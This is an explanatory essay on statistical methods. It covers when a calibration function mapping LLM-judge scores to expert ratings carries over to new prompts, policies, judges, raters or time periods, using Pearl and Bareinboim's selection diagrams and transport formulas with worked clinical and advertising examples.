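# When a calibration from scores to outcomes carries over to new datasets, policies and times

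## Scores, outcomes and the calibration function

In the evaluation of AI systems, a calibration function uses a score that is easy to obtain to estimate an outcome that is harder to obtain. Evaluators collect the score for every case and the outcome for a small number of cases. They use that small number to learn how scores relate to outcomes, then estimate the outcome for the remaining cases. Transport means reusing this relation outside the setting where evaluators learned it, whether on other cases, on other systems or in later months. Much of the theory of when transport succeeds comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

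Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, which compared ten large language models with the ward doctors of a public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists wrote reference diagnoses for 300 patient records. Rating every model's diagnosis of every record on four scales required more than 10,000 ratings, more than the panels could give. Three language models therefore scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 by comparing each one with the panel's reference. The panels rated only 330 diagnoses, 300 from language models and 30 from the wards.

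The judges were about one point stricter than the panels, so an average of the judges' marks would put every system too low. Bassett and colleagues learned a correction from the 330 diagnoses that had both kinds of rating and applied it to the rest. On a composite of diagnostic accuracy, alternative diagnoses and patient safety, the correction raised the best model, GPT-5.1, from 3.35 to 4.01 and the ward doctors from 2.50 to 3.57.

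### Notation

X is the prompt or case, here the patient's record, and A is the response, here the diagnosis. The score S is an easily obtained measurement that every case has. The outcome Y is the quantity of interest, here the panel's rating, and is harder to obtain. An outcome label is one observed value of Y. The judge is the model or procedure that produces S. The policy is the system that produces A, such as a model with its prompt, settings and tools. The ward doctors are also a policy, and in a clinical trial the policy is the treatment.

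An environment is one combination of case population, policy, judge, raters and period, and changing any of these makes a new environment. Evaluators learn the calibration function in the source environment and use it in the target environment. The definition includes the judge because judges differ widely on the same material. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five candidate judges on 6,853 decisions about whether a response met a stated criterion. Physicians had found the criterion met 77% of the time. GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower, while the largest open models had higher rates than the physicians.

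The calibration function is

f(s) = E[Y | S = s],

the average outcome among source cases whose score is s. (E followed by square brackets means an expected value.) In practice f is an estimate of that average. Evaluators can also let it depend on covariates x, which are other measured features of the case or the response, and write f(s, x). Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used the length of the response in this way, because judges often reward length whatever the quality.

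### Fitting the function

Bassett and colleagues fitted f by isotonic regression, as did Landesberg and Narayan. Isotonic regression picks the function with the smallest sum of squared errors on the labelled cases, among all functions that never fall as the score rises. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve. The usual algorithm, which *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) describes, sorts the cases by score and looks for any outcome that is higher than the next one. It replaces both with their average and repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it.

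| Score S | Outcome Y | After the first pooling | Fitted f(S) | Residual Y − f(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The outcomes 5 and 4 are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 4.5. This is still greater than the 3 that follows, so the algorithm pools all three cases and replaces each with their average, 4. The values are now 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, and the fitting stops.

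The outcomes average 3.8, and so do the fitted values, although the raw scores average only 3. The averages match because isotonic regression gives each pooled block the mean of its own outcomes, so the residuals in the block sum to zero. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proves this property in general. Because the average error is always zero on the sample used for fitting, it is not evidence that f is right anywhere else. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) extends a guarantee to test data, but assumes that the test cases and the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution.

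### From scores to a policy's mean outcome

To estimate how well a policy does, the evaluator collects fresh responses from it, has the judge score them, converts every score with f and takes the average:

estimated mean outcome = (f(S₁) + f(S₂) + … + f(Sₙ)) / n.

Five new responses with scores 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5 have a raw mean of 3.6. The table maps those scores to 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so the estimate is their mean, 4.4.

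This works because an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. If f(s) is the mean outcome at score s, then E[Y] = E[f(S)]. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "impute-then-average". Its design randomly splits cases into a large set, which has only the judge's verdicts, and a small set, which also has human labels. The relation between scores and outcomes is therefore the same in both sets, up to sampling error. The calibration doesn't need to transport, because both sets come from the same environment.

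Calibrating the scores can make estimates much more accurate. Landesberg and Narayan ran five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Calibration cut the typical error in a policy's estimated mean from 0.083 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. But the outcome Y was a rating by GPT-5, and the score S came from a much cheaper OpenAI model. The results therefore concern how well one model's ratings predict another's, and human experts' ratings may be harder to predict.

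The calibration function f is also built to estimate only averages. In the hospital study, 22% of ward diagnoses fell below a low-score cut-off of 2 on the raw scale, but fewer than 3% fell below 2.5 after calibration. Bassett and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter cut-off, since calibrated scores run about a point higher but the cut-off rose by only half a point. Pooling would produce some of the drop even without a stricter cut-off, because f replaces each outcome with a group average and so removes the extremes. To estimate the share of dangerous diagnoses, an evaluator should fit f to an outcome that records whether each diagnosis was dangerous.

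A level is the estimated mean outcome of one policy, and a ranking is the order of several policies. If f is wrong by the same amount for every policy, all the levels are wrong but the ranking stays the same. If f overestimates one policy more than another, the ranking can be wrong too. Even a rising f can change the order of the raw means. With the table above, a policy that always scores 2 has a raw mean of 2 and a calibrated mean of 4. A policy with three scores of 1 and two of 5 has a higher raw mean, 2.6, but a calibrated mean of only 3.2. A similar but much smaller change occurred in the hospital study, where Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third on the composite of all four scales before calibration and fifth after it, with gaps of about 0.01 between neighbours.

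Accuracy on levels and accuracy on rankings can even move in opposite directions. When Landesberg and Narayan added response length to f, the share of policy pairs in the right order rose from 91.8% to 94.4%, while the typical error in the levels grew slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026. (The error figures leave out one deliberately bad policy, which the ranking figures include.)

### Other meanings of "calibration"

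In machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to a classifier's stated confidence. A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out positive. The two uses are easy to confuse because isotonic regression is a standard tool for both. Here, the purpose is to estimate a policy's mean outcome, and a judge's score need not be a probability. A judge with perfectly calibrated confidence in its verdicts could still score a point lower than the experts.

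Some evaluators use "calibration" to mean choosing judges. For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models support people in crisis, three clinicians labeled a "calibration set" of 75 tasks, about a tenth of the total. Their labels were used to select the panel of three judge models that agreed best with the clinicians. High agreement makes a score more useful, but selecting a panel does not by itself produce a function from scores to outcomes.

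### What changes between source and target

The function f describes the average outcome at each score in the source environment, and those averages may differ in the target. If an evaluator uses f in the target, the error in the estimate of the target's average outcome is exactly the target average of the residual, Y − f(S). Mean transport is the condition that this average is zero, which evaluators can test with a small random sample of target labels.

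The function f may not carry over to a new dataset. Suppose f is fitted on summaries of news articles, and an evaluator applies it to answers that a chatbot composes from retrieved documents. A score of 4 for a summary that leaves little out may not correspond to the same human rating as a score of 4 for an answer that keeps to its sources. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which assembles panels of judge models, avoids this problem by fitting a separate isotonic curve for each judge within each dataset.

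The cases may stay the same when the policy changes. Suppose the evaluator learned f on a model that writes tersely and now wants to assess one that writes long, polished answers. If the judge gives higher scores for polish and the experts don't, a judge score of 4 corresponds to a lower expert rating for the new model than for the old one.

A calibration can fail over time even when the dataset and policy stay the same. For example, an evaluator might fit f in March, and by September the raters may have received stricter guidelines or the company that supplies the judge may have updated the model. The function fitted in March then describes a relation between scores and outcomes that no longer holds.

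Giving a new policy the same prompts does not guarantee a fair comparison. Landesberg and Narayan gave five policies the same prompts and learned f from one of them, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The function f showed no detectable average error for a rerun of that model, the same model under a different system prompt, or a larger Llama model. But it overestimated the mean outcome by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a policy that gave deliberately poor and confusing answers. Such an adversarial policy is an extreme case, so this result is little evidence of how often ordinary changes cause such errors.

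The same issue arises, less severely, in the hospital study. The wards and the models diagnosed the same 300 patients, but ten elevenths of the labels used for the correction were for diagnoses by language models. The correction cut the gap between GPT-5.1 and the wards from 0.85 to 0.44. That estimate relies on the panels and the judges disagreeing about doctors' diagnoses in the same way as they disagree about models' diagnoses, and 30 ward ratings provide little evidence of whether they do.

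### Reading a causal graph

To decide such questions in advance, we need to state what causes what. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another where the first directly influences the second. A missing arrow is a strong claim because it rules out any direct influence. A path is any route along the arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases with the same value of it. This can block or open the flow of information between the two ends of a path, depending on the path's shape.

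In a chain, one thing leads to another through a third, as in rain → wet pavement → falls. More people fall on rainy days. But conditioning on the middle of a chain blocks the path, so among days with equally wet pavements, rain makes no further difference to falls if wetness is the only way it causes them.

In a fork, two variables share a common cause, as in shoe size ← age → vocabulary. Children with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Among children of the same age, the association disappears, so conditioning on the common cause blocks the path.

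A collider has two arrows pointing into it, as in flat battery → car won't start ← empty tank. The rule is reversed here, because the path starts out blocked and conditioning on the collider opens it. Conditioning on one of the collider's effects, such as a call to the garage, also opens the path. A driver can't learn anything about the fuel from the state of the battery alone. But once the driver knows that the car won't start, finding that the battery is sound makes an empty tank much more likely.

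A block at any point on a longer path blocks the whole path. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the variables the analyst has conditioned on.

In an evaluation, the policy and the case influence the response A, and the response and the case influence both the score S and the outcome Y. Landesberg and Narayan draw S and Y as parallel measurements of the response, which forms a fork, S ← A → Y. The judge's score predicts the expert's verdict although neither causes the other. The hospital study has another fork, because the judges saw a reference diagnosis written by the same panel that rated one model's diagnosis of that patient. A mistaken reference can therefore push S and Y in the same direction and make the judges look more accurate than they are. This is a real risk, because when senior specialists re-diagnosed 20 of the most disputed records, nine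 of the ten models scored higher against the new diagnoses than the original panels did. However, Bassett and colleagues chose those 20 records for disagreement, so they are far from typical.

The policy affects the outcome through the chain policy → A → Y. Conditioning on the response would block that chain, but a response is a whole text, and two policies rarely produce the same one. Conditioning on the score does not block the chain in general, because S is an effect of A and does not lie between A and Y. Two responses with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to the experts, and the policy can affect which of them the experts see. The function f carries over to any new policy with the same judge and raters if the score is sufficient, meaning that the response carries no further information about the outcome given the score and the covariates. This must hold for responses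 from both the old and new policies. A change in the judge or the raters alters the arrows into S or Y themselves. Selection nodes mark where that may happen, and the letter E without brackets is reserved for them.

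## Selection diagrams and admissible sets

A selection diagram is a causal graph that describes two environments at once and marks where they may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) introduced it in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* for researchers in medicine and the social sciences who run an experiment in one population and want to know what the treatment would do in another, where they can only observe people. In Pearl and Bareinboim's standard example, the randomised trial takes place in Los Angeles and the researchers want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average.

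Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, looked for conditions under which experimental results can legitimately be transferred to another population, whereas textbooks had long listed what can go wrong. The theory also covers non-experimental relations, such as a calibration function.

In the formulas below, X is the treatment, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's papers, and E stands for the selection nodes, which they write as S. P is a probability in the source, and P* is the corresponding probability in the target.

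### Building the diagram

The analyst first draws one causal graph that holds in both environments. Each variable in it has a mechanism, the process that sets its value. We can write the mechanism for the trial's outcome as y = g(x, z, u), where x is the treatment, z is age and u represents all unmeasured causes. The graph shows which variables enter g but doesn't specify the form of g.

For each variable, the analyst then asks whether its mechanism, or the distribution of its unmeasured causes, might differ between the environments. If either might, the analyst adds a selection node E to the graph, with an arrow to that variable. One value of E represents the source, and another, e*, represents the target.

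An analyst can add a selection node on the suspicion that a mechanism differs between the two environments. Leaving one out is a substantive assumption that the mechanism is the same in both. In the two-city example, age affects both the treatment people seek and the outcome, the treatment affects the outcome, and E points only to age. Because no selection node points to the outcome, the analyst is assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities, which census data on age cannot support.

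The environments can also differ in which arrows they contain. If age affects the outcome in only one city, the analyst draws the arrow from age to the outcome and adds a selection node pointing to the outcome. The value of E then determines whether age has an effect. The construction does not cover arrows whose direction reverses between environments.

Selection nodes are easy to confuse with the selection variables in graphs of selection bias, which arises when the cases in a sample differ from the population they came from. Arrows run out of a selection node, but they run into a selection variable because the features of a case determine whether it enters the sample.

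### The transport formula

P(y | x) is the distribution of outcomes among people who received treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the distribution we would see if everyone received x, which is what a randomised trial estimates. The two differ whenever something else, such as age, affects both the treatment and the outcome.

An effect P*(y | do(x)) in the target is transportable if we can compute it uniquely from observational and experimental data from the source and observational data from the target. That is, every model that fits the selection diagram and those data must give the same value for the effect.

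A set of variables Z is admissible if Z and the treatment X together block every path from a selection node to the outcome Y once all arrows into X are deleted. We delete these arrows because a randomised trial overrides whatever normally decides who gets the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set "S-admissible" and write the condition as an independence, which in the present notation is (Y ⊥ E | Z, X).

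If Z is admissible, the effect of the treatment at each value of Z is the same in both environments. If Z also consists of measured variables that the treatment cannot affect, the average effect is transportable too:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The sum runs over the values of Z. The proof takes three lines:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, e*) P(z | do(x), e*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), e*)

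= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line splits the target population by Z, which is always allowed. The next drops e* from the outcome term, which is allowed only if Z is admissible. The last drops do(x) from the weights, because a treatment cannot change a person's age.

Suppose the trial in Los Angeles gives these recovery rates:

| Age | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without treatment | Share of Los Angeles | Share of New York |
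|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 50 and over | 50% | 40% | 30% | 60% |

In Los Angeles, 71% of treated people recover (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50), against 54% of untreated people, so the treatment adds 17 percentage points. For New York, the formula keeps each group's recovery rates and replaces the Los Angeles shares with New York's. There, 62% would recover with the treatment (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50) and 48% without it, a gain of 14 points.

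Demographers have reweighted rates this way for a century and call it standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim state the condition under which it gives the right answer.

### When reweighting is wrong

Now suppose that neither study recorded age, but both recorded language skill, which rises with age and does not itself affect the treatment or the outcome. New Yorkers have better language skills than people in Los Angeles. Should we reweight the Los Angeles result by language skill?

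Whether the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged depends on why language skills differ between the cities. Suppose both cities have the same age distribution, half young and half old, and New Yorkers learn the language earlier. The selection node E then points to skill, and its only path to the outcome is E → skill ← age → outcome. Skill is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on skill. The empty set is therefore admissible, and the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment.

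Reweighting by skill would introduce an error. Suppose the treatment adds 20 points for the young and 10 for the old, and both cities are half young and half old, so the average gain in each is 15. In Los Angeles, 20% of the young and 80% of the old have high skill, so highly skilled people there are mostly old and gain 12 points on average, while the rest gain 18. In New York, 80% of both age groups have high skill. Reweighting the Los Angeles gains to match New York's skill distribution gives 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 18 = 13.2, although the true average gain is 15.

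The skills might instead differ because New Yorkers are older. If the Los Angeles figures stay the same, skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, and 80% of New Yorkers are old, then the true gain in New York is 12. The selection node now points to age, which nobody measured, and language skill does not block the path from age to the outcome. Reweighting by skill moves the estimate only from 15 to 13.9, because skill is an imperfect proxy for age.

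The measured data may not show which of these explanations is true. Pearl and Bareinboim give a pair of diagrams that are statistically indistinguishable, but the effect is transportable in only one of them. They call transportability a causal notion mainly because the right formula depends on where the difference arises, and comparing the two distributions may not reveal that.

Some differences between populations never matter for a causal effect. For example, if people in New York differ only in being more inclined to seek the treatment, the selection node points only to the treatment, and the trial assigned treatment regardless of inclination.

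A variable that the treatment affects, such as a biomarker that a drug changes, needs different weights. These must be P*(z | do(x)), the variable's distribution in the target under treatment. If nothing confounds the drug and the biomarker, this distribution equals P*(z | x), which can be estimated from observational data in the target. A judge's score is also such a variable, since it comes after the policy, but an evaluator can usually run the new policy and observe its scores directly.

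### What "impossible" means

In the smallest diagram that rules out transport, the treatment affects the outcome, an unmeasured variable U affects both, and a selection node points to the outcome. Without U, the observed relation P*(y | x) in the target would equal the causal effect, so the experiment in the source would be unnecessary.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove the impossibility with two models that imply the same available data but different target effects. All variables in the models are binary. As an illustration, suppose a clinic offers two drugs, and its patients have a hidden trait with two forms, each found in half of them. Patients who choose for themselves always take the drug that matches their trait. In the source, a patient relapses exactly when the drug and trait don't match.

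The models differ only in the target. In model 1, the rule is reversed there, so patients relapse when drug and trait match. In model 2, everyone in the target relapses whatever they take.

| Share of patients who relapse | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, patients choose | 0 | 0 |
| Source, experiment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Target, patients choose | 1 | 1 |
| Target, experiment | 1/2 | 1 |

(The printed proof assigns the last two values to the wrong models, but its equations give the values shown here.) A researcher cannot determine the fourth row from the first three, however many patients she has data on, because the same data are consistent with two different answers. She needs an experiment in the target or a further assumption.

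The theory allows every variable to change the effect of every other. Pearl and Bareinboim describe this as a worst-case analysis and note that analysts who rule out some interactions can transport more. These further assumptions can be modest. Suppose that moving to the target shifts every patient's average outcome by the same amount under either drug. The difference between the drugs then carries over, although neither drug's average outcome does. For the same reason, a constant calibration error doesn't change a ranking of policies.

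### Algorithms and completeness

An effect can be transportable even when no set of pre-treatment variables is admissible. The general method uses the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The rules let an analyst drop an irrelevant observation, replace an action with an observation, or drop an action that has no effect, under conditions she can read off the graph. She starts from P(y | do(x), e*) and tries to reach an expression in which no term contains both e* and a do. She can then estimate the terms without e* from source experiments and the terms without a do from passive observation of the target.

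Pearl and Bareinboim work through a diagram with seven variables and two selection nodes. The result is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

The two terms containing a do-operator come from the experiment. The other two come from the target, where researchers need to measure only Z, W and T. Neither the experiment nor the target needs measurements of the diagram's remaining two covariates. An analyst can derive the formula before anyone collects data and use it to decide what to collect, which is perhaps the most practical use of the theory.

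The rules come with no set order of application. Pearl and Bareinboim's early recursive procedure handled many diagrams but missed some transportable effects. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2013 algorithm finds every transportable effect. It breaks the effect into factors, one for each group of variables connected by unmeasured common causes. For each factor, it checks whether the target's observational data are sufficient to compute it, and whether it is the same in both environments, so that it can be taken from the source experiment. If neither holds for some factor, the algorithm stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible.

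That part always contains what Bareinboim and Pearl call an s-hedge, which is a pair of nested groups of variables. Unmeasured common causes connect the variables within each group, and a selection node points into each group. The treatment is in the larger group but not the smaller one, and the smaller group feeds into the outcome. In the clinic, the larger group is drug and relapse, and the smaller is relapse alone. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it.

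An algorithm is complete if it finds a formula whenever one exists. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) explain in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* that if a complete algorithm fails, the given data cannot provide an answer without stronger assumptions. But completeness is relative to the diagram. If the diagram is wrong, the algorithm will return a formula that is wrong for the actual environments, without any warning.

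Bareinboim and Pearl later relaxed the set-up in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects* by allowing several source environments, which together can support a transfer that none of them supports alone. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, cautions that ordinary meta-analysis takes a weighted average of study results, including results from populations that differ from the target in ways that matter. He would use each study only for the mechanisms it shares with the target. For example, a study in a city with a different age distribution from the target's does not give the target's average effect, but it can still make the estimate of the effect at each age more precise.

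*General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extends the completeness results to soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes instead of fixing its value. Replacing one language model with another is a soft intervention, since the response still depends on the prompt.

### Purely statistical relations

A calibration function describes an ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x), rather than a causal effect, since nobody supposes that raising a score by hand would improve the response. The rules for transporting it therefore differ somewhat from those for causal effects.

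In principle an analyst could always estimate P*(y | x) by measuring X and Y in the target, so the aim is to measure less. Pearl and Bareinboim call a statistical relation observationally transportable over a set of variables if the source data, plus target data on that set alone, determine it. In one of their examples the analyst wants to predict X from Y in a new environment where labels are costly. Two other variables, Z₁ and Z₂, are available. The arrows are Z₂ → Z₁ → X → Y and Z₂ → Y, and a selection node points to Z₁, so only the relation between Z₂ and Z₁ can have changed. The analyst can re-estimate that relation in the target, take everything else from the source, and obtain the new predictor without measuring X or Y in the target.

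*From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives an example closer to calibration. An internet company records the format of each advertisement (X), whether the customer bought the product (Y) and the customer's age (W). Age affects both the choice of format and the purchase. The company is expanding to another country and wants to know P*(y | x), the purchase rate there among customers who see a given format.

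If the new country differs only in its age distribution, the company needs nothing from it except census figures:

P*(y | x) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) P(x | w) P*(w) / Σ_w P(x | w) P*(w)

Suppose 10% of young customers and 5% of old ones buy after a video advertisement, and the company shows videos to 80% of the young and 20% of the old. At home the age groups are equal in size, so 80% of the people who see a video are young and the purchase rate after a video is 9%. Abroad only 20% of customers are young, so the formula gives a purchase rate after a video of (0.10 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), which is 7.5%.

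Suppose instead that the ages are the same but the company reverses its strategy abroad, showing videos to 20% of the young and 80% of the old. The purchase rate among customers who see a video drops from 9% to 6%, although no customer behaves differently. The causal effect does not change, because 7.5% would buy in either country if everyone saw a video.

The reason is the path E → format ← age → purchase. A randomised experiment removes this path by deleting the arrows into the format. When the company only observes which format a customer saw, it conditions on a collider, which opens the path. A difference in how X comes about can therefore change a statistical relation even when it leaves the causal effect unchanged. To correct for this, the company needs its new strategy, P*(x | w), which it presumably knows.

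If the customers themselves buy differently abroad, a selection node points to the purchase. Correa and Bareinboim conclude that the company must then estimate P*(y | x) from scratch.

If x is the judge's score instead of the advertisement format, P(y | x) is the relation that a calibration function summarises. The function can therefore fail when the mix of cases that receive a given score changes, even if the raters would judge every response as before. Covariates can help, as age does in the advertising example. Among customers of the same age who saw the same format, the purchase rate is the same at home and abroad, whether the age distribution or the advertising strategy has changed. Which covariates help for a judge's score depends on the diagram for judges, policies and raters.

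Correa and Bareinboim also give an algorithm for such problems in general and prove it complete. Like the algorithm for causal effects, it splits the relation into factors. It takes a factor from the source if no selection node points into that factor and the source data determine it. It tries to compute the remaining factors from the target data.

The answer can include variables that are not in the original question. In one of their graphs, the task is to predict Y from Z, and another variable, D, also affects Y. The relation is then P(y | z) = Σ_d P(y | z, d) P(d). If the distribution of D changes, the analyst must measure D in the target. A change in the causes of Z does not alter the relation. A calibration can therefore still hold after a large shift in the distribution of scores, and it can fail even if the scores look the same.

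### The objection that nobody knows the diagram

All these results start from a diagram, and in most applications nobody can be sure that the diagram is correct. Pearl and Bareinboim wrote in 2014 that a selection diagram takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, because the analyst must also judge which mechanisms two populations share. In 2011 they had acknowledged that in practice people may have only part of the knowledge required.

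Pearl and Bareinboim reply that an analyst who claims to know nothing should draw a selection node into every variable. She then has to estimate everything from target data alone. If she reuses a result from the source, she is assuming that at least one mechanism stayed the same, whether or not she has drawn a graph. An evaluator who applies last spring's calibration function to a new model makes such an assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions attract criticism.

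This reply shows convincingly that an assumption is needed, but not that anyone can choose the right one. Two careful analysts may disagree about whether a selection node should point to the outcome, and the answer determines whether transport is possible. The diagram does make their disagreement precise. They can argue about whether doctors of the same seniority at two hospitals grade the same diagnosis alike, rather than whether the hospitals are "similar enough", and they may be able to collect evidence on how the doctors grade.

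Data can replace only part of the judgement. Machine learning researchers who work on domain adaptation, the adjustment of a model to a new data distribution, usually try to learn the differences from data. Some features of a diagram are testable because it implies independences that may not hold in the data, and there are methods for finding admissible sets from data. But when two diagrams imply the same distributions for everything measured, as in the language-skill example, the analyst cannot distinguish them with more data of the same kind. The analyst has to measure something new, such as age, or collect outcomes in the target.

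### The same assumption without a graph

Many statisticians and economists work with potential outcomes instead of graphs. The potential outcome Y_x is the outcome that a case would have under treatment x, whatever treatment it actually received. In this notation, for a pre-treatment Z, the assumption behind the transport formula is

P(Y_x = y | Z = z) = P*(Y_x = y | Z = z)

This means that, among people of the same age, the outcomes that would follow from treatment x have the same distribution in both cities. Averaging over P*(z) then gives the transport formula. The two notations are compatible because a structural causal model also defines potential outcomes, and Pearl and Bareinboim give the translation. Hünermund and Bareinboim present graphs as a middle ground between the potential-outcomes approach and the structural models of econometrics. The dispute is over which form makes the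 assumption easier to judge.

The equation requires fewer assumptions than a full diagram. A researcher can accept it without deciding what causes what among the other variables. But it is harder to judge, because she must assess it as a whole. Suppose New Yorkers learn language skills earlier than Angelenos. People with equal skills in the two cities then tend to differ in age, so they would not respond alike to a drug. The graph shows this, but without it she could easily assume that they would respond alike and that controlling for one more variable is a precaution.

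Pearl makes a similar complaint about mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. He calls independence conditions on potential outcomes "rather opaque" and shows that a widely used version is stricter than necessary. That version requires one set of covariates to remove the confounding from two relationships, although in some graphs this takes two separate sets. This is good evidence that people can misjudge such conditions, though it comes from a related problem and from the inventor of the rival notation. The equation may well be enough for a single set of covariates, but it is hard to see how anyone would find the right conditions for a formula like the one with three nested sums without a graph.

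Potential outcomes are more flexible than selection diagrams in one respect that matters for calibration. A missing selection node rules out any difference in a mechanism, so the outcome must have the same distribution in both environments at each value of Z. An evaluator who wants only a mean outcome can assume only that the averages are equal at each value of Z, even if outcomes in the target are more spread out. She can write this weaker condition as an equation between two expected values, but she can't draw it in a selection diagram. She can weaken it further by letting the averages differ at some values of Z, provided that the differences cancel over the target's mix of cases. For a calibration function, this last condition is mean transport. It is sufficient for one policy's level in one target, but the differences may not cancel in another mix of cases.

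## What breaks when the policy, the prompts, the judge or the raters change

The causal graph of an evaluation has four nodes: the prompt X (X no longer denotes a treatment), the response A, the score S and the outcome Y. X has arrows to A, S and Y, and A has arrows to S and Y. There is no arrow between S and Y.

The selection node E points to X when the prompts change, to A when the policy changes, to S when the judge changes and to Y when the raters change. The calibration can be f(S), which uses only the score, or f(S, X), which also uses the prompt. Either one carries over to the target if the variables it uses block every path from E to Y.

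### One selection node at a time

When only the prompts change, f(S) generally fails, because the path E → X → Y bypasses the score. Suppose that among responses with a score of 4, 90% are good if the prompt asks for advice and 60% if it asks for code. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common at that score, f(4) is 0.75. On a new set of prompts where 80% of the responses with a score of 4 are code, the true proportion of good responses at that score is 0.66. The function f(S, X) stays correct because every path out of E runs through X. At a score of 4, it still gives 0.9 for advice and 0.6 for code.

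This requires a full record of X, which is hard to get. Evaluators have the text of every prompt, but most prompts occur only once, so they can't estimate a separate average for each and instead group prompts by topic, language or length. The calibration then carries over only if the new prompts differ in no other way that affects the outcome at a given score. The source data also needs labels for every group. If all the labelled prompts were in English, f is undefined for prompts in Swahili.

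Even the full text can be insufficient when the raters wrote the prompts themselves. Suppose a website starts suggesting questions to its users, and novices begin to ask what only experts asked before. A user's expertise affects both the prompt and the rating, so the diagram now contains the path E → X ← expertise → Y. Conditioning on X opens this path, so the same question with the same score can get a different average rating because different people are asking it.

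With a new policy, E points to A, and the path E → A → Y passes through neither S nor X. Both f(S, X) and f(S) therefore fail unless the score is sufficient. For f(S, X), this means that responses to the same prompt that get the same score must have the same expected outcome. For f(S), the expected outcome at a given score must also be the same across prompts, because a new policy can change which prompts get the high scores.

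A new judge breaks both functions in a less obvious way. The score S is a collider on the path E → S ← A → Y, so conditioning on it opens the path. Suppose half of all responses are good, and the old judge passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the responses that pass are good. If a new judge still passes 90% of the good ones but also passes half of the bad ones, only 64% of the responses that pass are good, even though the responses and raters are the same. Conditioning on the prompt as well doesn't help, because the open path runs through the response.

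Recalibrating for a new judge, however, requires no new outcome labels. The evaluator can run the new judge on the old labelled responses and refit f to the new scores and the old labels, because the raters' view of those responses hasn't changed. This does require the text of the responses, which is a good reason to keep it.

Changing the raters adds a direct arrow from E to Y, which no covariate can block. The new raters therefore have to supply labels, but they can label responses that the judge has already scored.

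| What changes | E points to | f(S) | f(S, X) | What restores the calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | X | Fails in general | Holds with a full record of X | Covariates for how the prompts differ |
| Policy | A | Fails unless S alone is sufficient | Fails unless S is sufficient given X | Covariates for how the responses differ, or new labels |
| Judge | S | Fails | Fails | New scores for the old labelled responses |
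| Raters | Y | Fails | Fails | New labels |

### Why the score must be sufficient

Landesberg and Narayan connect their method to selection diagrams with a simpler rule. They write that calibration transports when no selection mechanism points into Y given (X, A, S). The rule would be correct for a function of the prompt, the response and the score together. But f doesn't use the response, and leaving it out matters. The value of f is an average over all the responses that could lie behind a score:

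f(s, x) = Σ_a E[Y | x, a, s] P(a | x, s)

If no selection node points to Y, the expected outcome of each response is the same in the source and the target. The calibration averages these expected outcomes using the weights P(a | x, s), which describe the mix of responses that receive score s at a given x. A new policy can change that mix and therefore the average. If sufficiency holds, E[Y | x, a, s] is the same for every response in the mix, so changing the weights does not change the average.

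Taken literally, the rule is too permissive. Raters who see only the prompt and the response give the same verdict whichever model wrote the response, so a new policy never needs an arrow into Y. Under the rule, the calibration would therefore transport to any new judge and any new policy, including the deliberately unhelpful policy for which Landesberg and Narayan's own calibration was wrong by 0.31. However, Landesberg and Narayan draw dashed arrows from the policy and the environment to mark where the relation between S and Y may shift, and they count a shift of policy as an arrow into Y. On that reading, the rule is safe but nearly circular, because it amounts to the claim that the calibration transports when the relation it describes has not changed.

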